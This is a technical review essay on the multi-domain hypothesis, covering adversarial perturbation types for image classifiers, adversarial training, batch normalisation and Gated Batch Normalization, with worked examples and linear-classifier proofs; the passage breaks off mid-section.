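# The multi-domain hypothesis: are different types of adversarial perturbation different input distributions?

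## Perturbation types, adversarial training and batch normalisation

The multi-domain hypothesis is that clean images and images altered by different kinds of adversarial attack come from different statistical distributions, and that a neural network classifying them should therefore normalise each kind with its own statistics. Liu, Tang and colleagues proposed it in December 2020 in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*. The hypothesis connects the study of adversarial examples with batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks.

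### Three ways to measure a small change

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a measure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal version. Take an image x that the network classifies correctly. An adversarial example is any valid image within distance ε of x that the network puts in some other class. The number ε is the budget, and the choice of distance determines the perturbation type. Writing δ for the change to the image, the three common distances are the norms

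$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the ℓ2 norm is their Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as a standard benchmark for robustness. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues allow an attacker the following budgets on this dataset, and much of the later work uses the same ones.

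| Norm | Budget | Concentrated on as few values as possible | Spread evenly over all 3,072 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 | 12 values moved across their whole range | 0.004 each, about 1 brightness level in 255 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1 value moved across half its range | 0.009 each, about 2 levels |
| ℓ∞ | 0.03 | no advantage in concentrating | 0.03 each, about 8 levels |

An ℓ1 attacker can turn four black pixels white and leave the rest of the image unchanged. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly, and the result looks like faint grain over the whole image. An ℓ2 attack falls between the two, changing many pixel values, some much more than others.

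None of the three budgets contains another. Moving every value by 0.03, the full ℓ∞ budget, produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.03 × √3072 ≈ 1.66, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, and an ℓ1 length of about 92, against a budget of 12. The four white pixels exceed the ℓ∞ budget by a factor of 33. A network that resists every permitted change of one type is therefore not guaranteed to resist the other two types.

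### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train the network on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The attacker looks for the permitted change to the input that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the defender looks for weights that keep even that loss small (the outer minimum).

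Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at the image, often with a small random shift. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values and takes a small step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If this takes the perturbation outside the budget, the attack moves it back to the nearest permitted point. The attack repeats these steps perhaps ten times during training and more in testing. The network then trains on the perturbed image with its correct label.

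The step depends on the norm, which is why the perturbation types look different. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the best step for each norm. Under ℓ∞, every value moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under ℓ2, the values move in proportion to their gradients. Under ℓ1, the whole step goes to the single value with the largest gradient, which makes the attack very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh update a larger group of high-gradient values at once. *Mind the box* (2021) later justified this shortcut by showing that the best ℓ1 step spreads over several values once the calculation includes the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

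### Why protection doesn't carry over

Adversarial training works fairly well against the type of attack used in training. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a separate ResNet-18 against each of three norms and then attacked each network under all three. Their ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 (about 0.031). The last column gives union accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack of every type.

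| Training attack | Clean images (%) | ℓ∞ attack (%) | ℓ2 attack (%) | ℓ1 attack (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |

Robustness transfers unevenly between perturbation types. A model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations has almost no robustness to ℓ1, while a model trained on ℓ1 comes within four points of the ℓ2-trained model on ℓ2. Croce and Hein attribute this to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations being very different, with ℓ2 as an intermediate case.

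Tramèr and Boneh use a toy model to show why robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations can conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each only faintly correlated with the label. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists ℓ∞ noise, because a small change can't flip a value of that size, but an ℓ1 attacker can flip it by concentrating the whole budget on that feature. A classifier that sums the weak features resists ℓ1 attacks, because changing a few of them has little effect, but a tiny ℓ∞ shift to all of them reverses the sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for suitable budgets, no classifier on this data can have an average error below one half across the two attacks, which is what a constant guess achieves. The model explains how robustness to one type of perturbation can depend on features that another type destroys,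 but real images are far more complicated, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

Union accuracy is the stricter measure, and the one that matters for security, since an attacker can pick whichever type works on a given image. It can't exceed the lowest of the single-type accuracies, as *S2O* (2026) points out, and it can fall below all of them when different attacks defeat different images, as in the ℓ2 row above. An average can be much higher. The ℓ∞-trained network averages 38.0% over the three attacks but has a union accuracy of 6.3%. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" differently, for the plain average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores, which is a much easier target.

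### Training one network on several types

The obvious remedy is to include all the attacks in training, and there are three standard recipes. Tramèr and Boneh introduced two of them. Their "avg" strategy (AVG) makes an adversarial example of each type from every training image and averages the losses. Their "max" strategy (MAX) also makes all of them, but trains only on the one with the highest loss:

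$$\text{AVG: } \frac{1}{3}\sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\qquad\quad \text{MAX: } \max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

MAX aims directly at the worst case, so it matches union accuracy more closely. AVG makes use of every attack it has paid for.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that both recipes run each attack in isolation. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), runs a single attack. At each step it tries an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ update from the current perturbation, projects each back into its own budget, and keeps whichever gives the highest loss, so the attack can switch between types as it proceeds. MSD also takes less computation than either recipe, because the three trial updates share one gradient.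 In Croce and Hein's timings, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 151 seconds with ℓ∞ training alone, 306 with MSD, 466 with MAX and 479 with AVG.

Croce and Hein also counted which type of attack was strongest during this kind of training. In both MAX and MSD, it was usually ℓ∞, with ℓ1 three to four times less frequent and ℓ2 almost never strongest. Geometry explains at least part of this. A linear classifier that withstands the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks at these budgets also withstands ℓ2 attacks up to a length of about 0.62, which covers the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein therefore proposed dropping ℓ2 from training and alternating between ℓ∞ and ℓ1. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still trains on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 jointly. This is a first reason to question whether ℓ2 needs separate treatment, although an attack can be redundant for training and still have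 distinct statistics.

### AutoAttack

These accuracies depend on the attack used to measure them, because a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues had some grounds for trusting PGD, because when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, the runs ended at very similar losses. But PGD fails badly on some networks. Maini and colleagues trained a network against ℓ1 PGD that coped reasonably well with that attack, but its accuracy was only 7.9% under a wider set of ℓ1 attacks, some of which use no gradients.

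Croce and Hein attributed some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and some to its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. When they divided the output scores of one published defence by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, PGD began to succeed against it.

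Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size (APGD), one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. On more than 50 defended networks from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two, and for 13 the drop was over ten points. AutoAttack originally covered ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and they extended it to ℓ1 in 2021. They present it as a minimal test for a new defence. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of a particular defence, can still do better.

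### Batch normalisation

AVG, MAX and MSD all change the training data and leave the network's architecture as it was. The multi-domain hypothesis directs attention to one part of that architecture. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that rescales the signals inside a network to a common range, which makes training faster and more stable. Networks train on small groups of images called mini-batches. For each channel (the output of one learned filter), the layer takes the m values in the mini-batch and computes

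$$\mu=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(x_i-\mu)^2,\qquad \hat x_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\xi}},\qquad y_i=\gamma\hat x_i+\beta,$$

where ξ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In convolutional networks, the kind in most of these experiments, the average also runs over all positions in the image.

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the normalisation statistics from the affine parameters. The statistics, the mean μ and variance σ², are measured from the data. The network learns the affine parameters, the scale γ and shift β, by gradient descent, like any other weight. Some multi-branch designs duplicate only the statistics, while others duplicate both.

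The statistics also behave differently in training and in use. During training they come from the current mini-batch, so an image's output depends partly on its neighbours. At test time that would be undesirable, and the layer uses stored running statistics instead, which training updates after every mini-batch:

$$\mu_{\text{run}}\leftarrow\lambda\,\mu_{\text{run}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mu,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{run}}\leftarrow\lambda\,\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+(1-\lambda)\,\sigma^2,$$

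with λ typically near 1.

Ioffe and Szegedy note that the normalised values have mean 0 and variance 1 as long as the elements of each mini-batch come from the same distribution. Suppose instead that half the values in a channel come from clean images, with mean 0 and variance 1, and half from attacked images, with mean 4 and variance 1. The pooled mean is 2. The pooled variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their means, 1 + 4 = 5, so the layer subtracts 2 and divides by √5 ≈ 2.24. The mixture now has mean 0 and variance 1, but the clean group has a mean of about −0.89 and the attacked group about +0.89, and each has less than half its former spread. Many networks follow this layer with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If each group is roughly bell-shaped, with γ = 1 and β = 0, about 2% of the clean values and 98% of the attacked values stay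 positive. If each group were normalised with its own statistics, half of its values would.

The effect depends heavily on the size of the gap. If the attacked group's mean is 0.2 instead of 4, the pooled variance is 1.01, and 46% of clean values and 54% of attacked ones get through. A statistical test on enough images would detect a difference that small, but the difference would hardly affect the network. Even the larger gap need not stop the network from working, since the later layers train on the pooled values and can adapt to them.

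Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, give an example of such adaptation from object detection. One part of their detector processes five sets of features with different distributions. The average precision (the standard detection score) was 39.1 whether they pooled the statistics or separated them, provided they did the same in training and testing. Separating the statistics and also giving each set its own γ and β raised the score only to 39.2. Training with pooled statistics and testing with separate ones reduced it to 2.1.

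Separate statistics are an older idea from domain adaptation, the problem of making a network trained on one source of images, or domain, work on another. Images from a new domain shift the means and variances inside the network even when they show the same objects, so the old statistics no longer centre the signals properly. Measuring new statistics for each domain removes that shift and lets all the domains share the remaining weights. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) adapted networks by changing only the statistics, and *Domain-Specific Batch Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Chang, You and colleagues, 2019) gave each domain its own batch-normalisation layers from the start of training.

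Using the wrong batch normalisation statistics can greatly increase a network's error. Wu and Johnson took a network trained on ordinary photographs and tested it on copies with altered contrast, where it got 40.8% wrong. Recomputing the statistics on altered images, without changing the weights, cut that error to 33.1% but raised the error on ordinary photographs from 23.4% to 39.7%. In domain adaptation, whoever runs the network usually knows which domain an image belongs to, but an attacker does not provide that label.

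## The hypothesis and the network designed around it

### From two domains to four

The idea that attacked images form their own domain came from an unexpected training result. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained large networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255. One network used hybrid adversarial training, which mixes clean images and attacked copies of them in every mini-batch. It classified 20.9% of test images correctly under a 2,000-step PGD attack. A network trained only on the attacked copies reached 39.2%, so adding clean images cut robustness almost in half.

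Xie and Yuille explained this with the two-domain hypothesis, that clean images and adversarial images come from two different domains. In a footnote, they wrote more cautiously that the natural images in a dataset and the adversarial images made from them may come from two different distributions. They had some grounds for this, since earlier work had found that adversarial images produce noisier signals inside a network than their clean originals, and several research groups had built detectors that separate the two. If the hypothesis is right, a batch normalisation layer that receives both kinds of image has to estimate one mean and one variance for a mixture of two distributions.

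To test the explanation, they gave each layer two branches, a design that Xie, Tan and colleagues had recently used to improve accuracy on clean images. Clean mini-batches went through one branch and attacked mini-batches through the other, and both shared the rest of the network. The network, trained on the same mixture as before, now reached 38.3% accuracy under attack when it used the adversarial branch, about the same as a network trained without clean images.

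Xie and Yuille also report cases where the problem doesn't arise. With a budget of 8 levels instead of 16, a network with ordinary batch normalisation remained robust when trained on the mixture. Other groups had achieved the same on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). Xie and Yuille suggest that a smaller budget or simpler images make the two domains similar enough for a single set of statistics to work for both.

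A year later, Liu and colleagues extended the idea into the multi-domain hypothesis, with four domains instead of two: clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They based it on two observations. Methods that train on several norms at once still performed poorly against the individual types, which the hypothesis could explain. Different perturbation types also produced different batch normalisation statistics when each had its own branch.

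The extension does not fit easily with the exceptions that Xie and Yuille listed. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on the same three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8 levels on CIFAR-10. Perhaps the gaps between ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images cause harm where the gap between clean and ℓ∞ images does not, or perhaps separate branches help on these datasets for some other reason; the hypothesis alone is not enough to determine which.

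"Domain" is also used more loosely here than in domain adaptation. Whether an image is a sketch doesn't depend on the network that processes it, but an adversarial image is the output of an attack on one particular network. As training changes that network's weights, the same attack produces different images. The attacked image also approaches the clean one as the budget ε shrinks to zero. The hypothesis therefore concerns particular attacks, at particular budgets, on a particular network, and a finding at one setting may not hold at another.

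### Four claims

The argument from the hypothesis to a better defence depends on four claims: the distributions differ, a network can tell them apart, pooling their statistics does harm, and separating them helps against an attacker who knows the design. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and they need different evidence.

Taken literally, the claim that the distributions differ is almost certainly true, since changing the images nearly always changes their distribution. The interesting question is how large the difference is and where in the network it appears. Mathematicians can answer this exactly for simple models such as linear classifiers, but for a deep network, researchers have to measure the means and variances at each layer. If the network was trained with separate branches, those branches could drift apart during training, so differences in their running statistics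 reflect the training procedure as well as the images.

Whether a network can tell the types apart is a matter of how accurately it labels new images by type. For two equally common types with distributions P and Q, the best possible detector has accuracy

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. A detector that reliably beats a coin toss therefore proves that the distributions differ.

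Being able to tell two types of input apart doesn't prove that pooling them does harm. In the earlier example, the clean and attacked groups have variance 1 in a channel and means only 0.2 apart, so a detector that sees this channel alone is right at most 54% of the time. With 400 such channels, independent of one another, a detector that combines them can be right about 98% of the time. Yet pooling would do hardly any damage, because pooled normalisation still treats the two groups almost identically in every channel.

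To show that pooling does harm, researchers need to train two networks on the same images with the same attacks, changing only how the networks compute their statistics. Xie and Yuille's comparison of 20.9% with 38.3% comes close, but each of their branches is a complete batch normalisation layer with its own scale γ and shift β, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mean and variance. They also restored robustness with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from each image separately and has no branches. That result supports the view that pooled statistics were the problem in their setting, but it is weaker support for giving each domain its own set.

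Testing the claim about an informed attacker requires adaptive attacks, because the types in the hypothesis describe the images that standard attacks produce, and an attacker can produce others. The image also doesn't always determine the type. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.002 gives an ℓ1 length of about 6 and an ℓ2 length of about 0.11, which is within all three budgets. An attacker can look for perturbations that a detector mislabels, including as clean. Even if the network withstood such attacks, that wouldn't confirm that pooling was harmful, because the extra branches also add parameters, which could explain the gain.

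### Why the network needs a gate

During training, the people running the attacks know which attack produced each image, but at test time nobody does. Xie and Yuille acknowledged this and measured their network with each branch in turn. The clean branch classified 79.3% of clean images correctly. The adversarial branch reached 38.3% under attack, but its accuracy on clean images was 64.4%, about 15 points lower. Anyone using the network would have to pick a branch in advance, and neither one achieves both 79.3% and 38.3%. That was acceptable for a study of what goes wrong in training, but a deployed defence can't depend on someone choosing the right branch for every image.

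Choosing a branch is harder with three perturbation types, because there are four branches and each suits one kind of input. Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate, a small sub-network that estimates the input's type from the network's internal signals and weights the branches accordingly. A few months earlier, Lo and Patel (2020) had combined branches with a learned selector in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, but they used a single branch for all norm-bounded attacks.

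### Training and testing with four branches

Gated Batch Normalization replaces an ordinary batch normalisation layer with four parallel branches and a gate. Number the branches 0 for clean images and 1, 2 and 3 for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Leaving out the scale and shift, branch k turns an incoming value x into

$$\hat x^{(k)}=\frac{x-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\xi}},\qquad k=0,1,2,3,$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ come only from inputs of type k. The gate takes the features arriving at the layer and produces four weights, $g_0$ to $g_3$, which are never negative and add up to 1. They express how likely the gate considers each type.

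One training step goes as follows.

1. Take a mini-batch of clean images, $B_0$.
2. Attack those images under each of the three norms, which gives three more mini-batches, $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$.
3. Pass each mini-batch $B_k$ through the network separately, using branch k in every gated layer. Only that branch's statistics change.
4. In every gated layer, let the gate predict the type of the input, and compute its loss against the true type.
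5. Compute the classification loss on all four mini-batches, and use both losses to update the network and its gates.

For an input of type k, the gate's loss is

$$L_{\text{gate}}=-\log g_k(x).$$

This is zero when the gate puts all its weight on the correct type and about 1.39 when it gives each type a quarter. The classification part of the objective is, up to a constant factor,

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{3}L\big(\theta^{(k)},\,x+\delta_k,\,y\big)\Big],$$

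where $\theta^{(k)}$ means the network running through its k-th branches, $\delta_0=0$, and the other $\delta_k$ are the perturbations that the attacks find within their budgets. Apart from the branches, this is the AVG recipe with clean images added. A fair test of the branches would therefore compare the network with AVG training that also includes clean images.

At test time the type is unknown, and the procedure changes.

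1. At each gated layer, compute the four gate weights from the incoming features.
2. Normalise the features four times, once with each branch's stored running statistics.
3. Add the four results together, weighted by the gate, and pass the sum to the next layer.
4. After the last layer, output the class with the highest score.

The sum in the third step is

$$\hat x=\sum_{k=0}^{3} g_k(x)\,\hat x^{(k)}.$$

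Liu and colleagues also tried a hard gate, which uses only the branch with the largest weight.

Each branch only shifts and rescales a channel, and a weighted sum of such operations is again a shift and a rescaling. If we ignore ξ, the whole layer reduces to $\hat x = ax-b$, with $a=\sum_k g_k/\sigma_k$ and $b=\sum_k g_k\mu_k/\sigma_k$. A gated layer is therefore ordinary normalisation whose shift and scale vary from image to image. They vary only through the four weights $g_k$, which apply to every channel in the layer.

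### One value through one layer

Suppose that an image attacked under ℓ∞ produces the value 1.5 in some channel. The statistics and gate weights below are invented.

| Branch | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised value | Gate weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| ℓ1 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
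| ℓ∞ | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |

The layer outputs the sum of these contributions, 0.475. In training, the same input value would have gone through the ℓ∞ branch alone and come out as 0.25. So even when the gate gives the right type the most weight, the later layers receive slightly different values from those they were trained on. The mismatch disappears as that weight approaches 1, but it could matter when the weight is spread more evenly across types, given how badly Wu and Johnson's detector performed when its statistics differed between training and testing.

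A hard gate would output 0.25 here, avoiding the mismatch. But if a small change to the image gave ℓ2 the largest weight, the hard gate's output would jump to 0.80, whereas the weighted sum would change gradually. Picking the largest weight also gives an attacker no useful gradient through the gate. That can make a standard gradient attack fail without making the network safer, so a hard gate needs especially careful testing.

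Now suppose the attacker finds a perturbation that leaves this value at 1.5 but moves the gate weights to 0.70 for clean and 0.10 for each of the others. The weighted sum rises from 0.475 to 1.285, and a hard gate would output 1.50. The attacker has changed the layer's output only by changing the gate weights. A network with one set of statistics, or with a branch fixed in advance, does not have this weakness.

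### Separating the types and aligning them

The branches are meant to bring the four kinds of input into one shared representation, so that the remaining layers can treat them alike. Li and colleagues had suggested in their work on domain adaptation that a network's weights store information about the classes, while its normalisation statistics store information about the domain. If so, separate statistics would absorb the differences between perturbation types. Liu and colleagues describe the task in terms of invariant risk minimisation, which treats each source of data as an environment and aims for one predictor that works well in all of them. Here, each perturbation type is an environment.

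This aim conflicts with the gate, because the branches are meant to remove the same differences between types that the gate uses to identify them. If one layer removed every trace of the type, the gates in all later layers would do no better than chance, which is 25% accuracy on four equally common kinds of input. An accurate gate deep in the network is therefore evidence that the features reaching it are not invariant.

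The two can coexist because normalisation equalises only the mean and variance of each channel. For example, one type of input might give values of +1 or −1 with equal probability, while another gives 0 in 99% of cases and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal probability. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged, but a few values are enough to tell them apart. A ReLU then makes their means differ as well, at 0.5 and 0.05. The next gated layer would have this new difference to correct, and its gate could use it to distinguish the two types of input. The branches guarantee this limited alignment at each gated layer, but whether the final representation is close to invariant depends on what the rest of the network learns.

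### The journal version

The hypothesis is less prominent in later accounts of the method. In the abstract of the 2020 preprint, Liu and colleagues proposed the multi-domain hypothesis and introduced Gated Batch Normalization as a design that follows from it. They revised the preprint in August 2023, and the work appeared in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, online in 2023 and in print in June 2024. In the journal abstract, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024, *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-Norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*) don't mention domains. They write instead that different perturbations "induce different statistical properties", which batch normalisation statistics can separate and characterise. The goal is now a "perturbation-invariant" representation.

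The new wording is easier to defend because it describes what perturbations do inside a network, which researchers can measure, rather than where the images come from. It covers the first half of the argument, that the distributions differ and that a network can tell them apart, but not the claim that pooling the statistics does harm. However, Liu and colleagues still give each perturbation type its own branch and present the branches as a way to improve robustness, so the design depends on the other two claims as much as it did in 2020.

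## What the mathematics of linear classifiers shows

Liu and colleagues support the hypothesis with measurements and a short proof about linear classifiers, which multiply each input value by a weight, add up the results and predict one of two classes from the sign of the total. These models are too simple to classify photographs reliably, but the best attack on them has an exact formula, so the researchers can calculate the distance between the distributions rather than estimate it.

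### The proof

A linear classifier gives an input x the score wᵀx + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The label y is +1 or −1, and the prediction is right when the score has the same sign as y. Liu and colleagues allow any loss that never falls as the score moves towards the wrong side, which includes the usual losses. The strongest attack is then the permitted change δ that makes y·wᵀδ as negative as possible. For each norm, this attack has the same form as the best PGD step, with the weights in place of the gradient. The table gives the result for a classifier with four inputs and weights w = (4, 2, 2, 1).

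| Norm | Change to an image with y = +1 |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −ε × (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| ℓ2 | −ε × (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
| ℓ1 | −ε × (1, 0, 0, 0) |

With each of these perturbations, the attacker makes the same change to every image of one class and the opposite change to every image of the other. So the attacked images of a class are the clean images of that class, all moved by one constant vector.

Liu and colleagues compare the moved distributions by their Wasserstein distance. For two distributions P and Q, it is

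$$W_2(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,\|u-v\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where π ranges over all the ways of pairing points from P with points from Q. It is the root-mean-square distance between partners under the best possible pairing. If P and Q are copies of the same distribution, moved by vectors a and b, the distance is just the length of a − b. Pairing each point with its own copy achieves that figure, and no pairing can do better, because the two means are already that far apart.

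With the same budget ε for every norm and d input values, the three distances within one class are

$$W_2(\ell_1,\ell_\infty)=\varepsilon\sqrt{d-1},\qquad W_2(\ell_1,\ell_2)=\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2\,\frac{\max_i|w_i|}{\|w\|_2}},\qquad W_2(\ell_2,\ell_\infty)=\varepsilon\sqrt{d+1-2\,\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}}.$$

For the four-input classifier, they are 1.73ε, 0.63ε and 1.18ε. All three are positive for any classifier that uses more than one input value, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation types belong to different domains.

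### What a positive distance establishes

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is zero only when they are identical, so a positive distance shows that they differ but not whether the difference matters.

The ℓ∞ length of a change never exceeds its ℓ2 length, which never exceeds its ℓ1 length. If all three norms share the same budget ε, every permitted ℓ1 change is also a permitted ℓ2 change, and every permitted ℓ2 change is also a permitted ℓ∞ change. A classifier that resists the ℓ∞ attack then resists the other two, so one defence is enough even though the distributions are still a positive distance apart.

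By the same argument, attacks of a single type produce different distributions when their budgets differ. Two ℓ∞ attacks with budgets of 0.03 and 0.02 move a class in the same direction by different amounts, and for images the size of CIFAR-10's, the resulting distributions are 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55 apart. That is more than the distance of 0.5 between clean images and images attacked under ℓ2 with a budget of 0.5. Every budget would be its own domain if any positive distance were enough to make a new one. Using the size of the distance instead would give more reason to put the two ℓ∞ budgets in separate branches than to separate clean and ℓ2 images.

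Real attacks on real images show something similar. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained a vision transformer, a type of image network, to identify which of nine attacks had produced a CIFAR-10 image. The network was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. It could partly tell attacks apart even when they shared the same norm and budget, so the algorithm and its settings also make detectable differences to the images. It failed on two of the attacks, one of them an ℓ2 attack that often stopped early and left the image almost unchanged. The norm is one of several ways to sort adversarial images, and neither the proof nor this experiment gives a reason to prefer it.

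Liu and colleagues also calculate the distances one class at a time, so their proof does not directly apply to batch normalisation, which pools images of all classes. The attack pushes the two classes in opposite directions. If both are equally common, the pushes cancel, and the attacked images have the same overall mean as the clean ones. The variance can still change, since an attack on a reasonably good classifier moves the two classes towards each other.

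Things look simpler still along the one direction that decides the prediction. Liu and colleagues don't make the following calculation, but it is a single step from their formulas. Multiplying each best perturbation by the weights gives

$$y\,w^{\mathsf T}\delta_p=-\,\varepsilon_p\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The quantity ‖w‖_q is called the dual norm. It is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ attack, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for ℓ2, and the largest absolute weight for ℓ1. The attack type affects the score only through the product of the budget and the dual norm. In the four-input example the dual norms are 9, 5 and 4, so it is easy to choose budgets that make the three attacks equally strong.

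| Attack | Budget | Change to an image with y = +1 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.20 | (−0.200, −0.200, −0.200, −0.200) | −0.20 × 9 = −1.8 |
| ℓ2 | 0.36 | (−0.288, −0.144, −0.144, −0.072) | −0.36 × 5 = −1.8 |
| ℓ1 | 0.45 | (−0.450, 0, 0, 0) | −0.45 × 4 = −1.8 |

These are three different distributions of images, between 0.17 and 0.43 apart. Suppose the clean scores average +3 in one class and −3 in the other, with a variance of 1 within each class. Over both classes, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 + 9 = 10. After any of the three attacks, the class averages are +1.2 and −1.2, so the mean is still 0 and the variance is 1 + 1.44 = 2.44. A normalisation layer on the score might use separate statistics for clean and attacked images, but separate branches for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ would all hold the same statistics.

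A deep network has many channels, and most won't line up with the direction that decides the prediction. A channel that responded only to the fourth input value would shift by 0.2 under the ℓ∞ attack, 0.072 under ℓ2 and nothing under ℓ1. Different attack types can therefore produce different statistics inside a network. In this example, though, the attacks differ only in directions that have no effect on the classifier's output. When attacks are not matched in strength, their statistics will also differ because one is stronger, as they would for two ℓ∞ attacks of different strengths.

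### When one classifier cannot resist both types

One of the observations behind the hypothesis was that networks trained on several norms at once do poorly on each of them. Tramèr and Boneh had already given a possible reason for this, based on the toy model with one strong feature and many weak ones. In full, the model is

$$y=\pm1 \text{ with equal probability},\qquad x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),$$

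where η = α/√d for some constant α. Each weak feature has a mean of +η or −η, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier beats guessing on average against ℓ∞ attacks with budget 2η and ℓ1 attacks with budget 2. They call such attack types mutually exclusive. The proof needs only one attack of each type. The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, which turns a mean of +η into −η, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The ℓ1 attacker leaves the weak features alone and flips the sign of the strong one, which changes it by 2.

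When d = 3,072, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.977, the ℓ∞ budget is 0.072. The two obvious classifiers perform as follows against these attacks.

| Classifier | Clean (%) | After the ℓ∞ attack (%) | After the ℓ1 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7 | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.7 |

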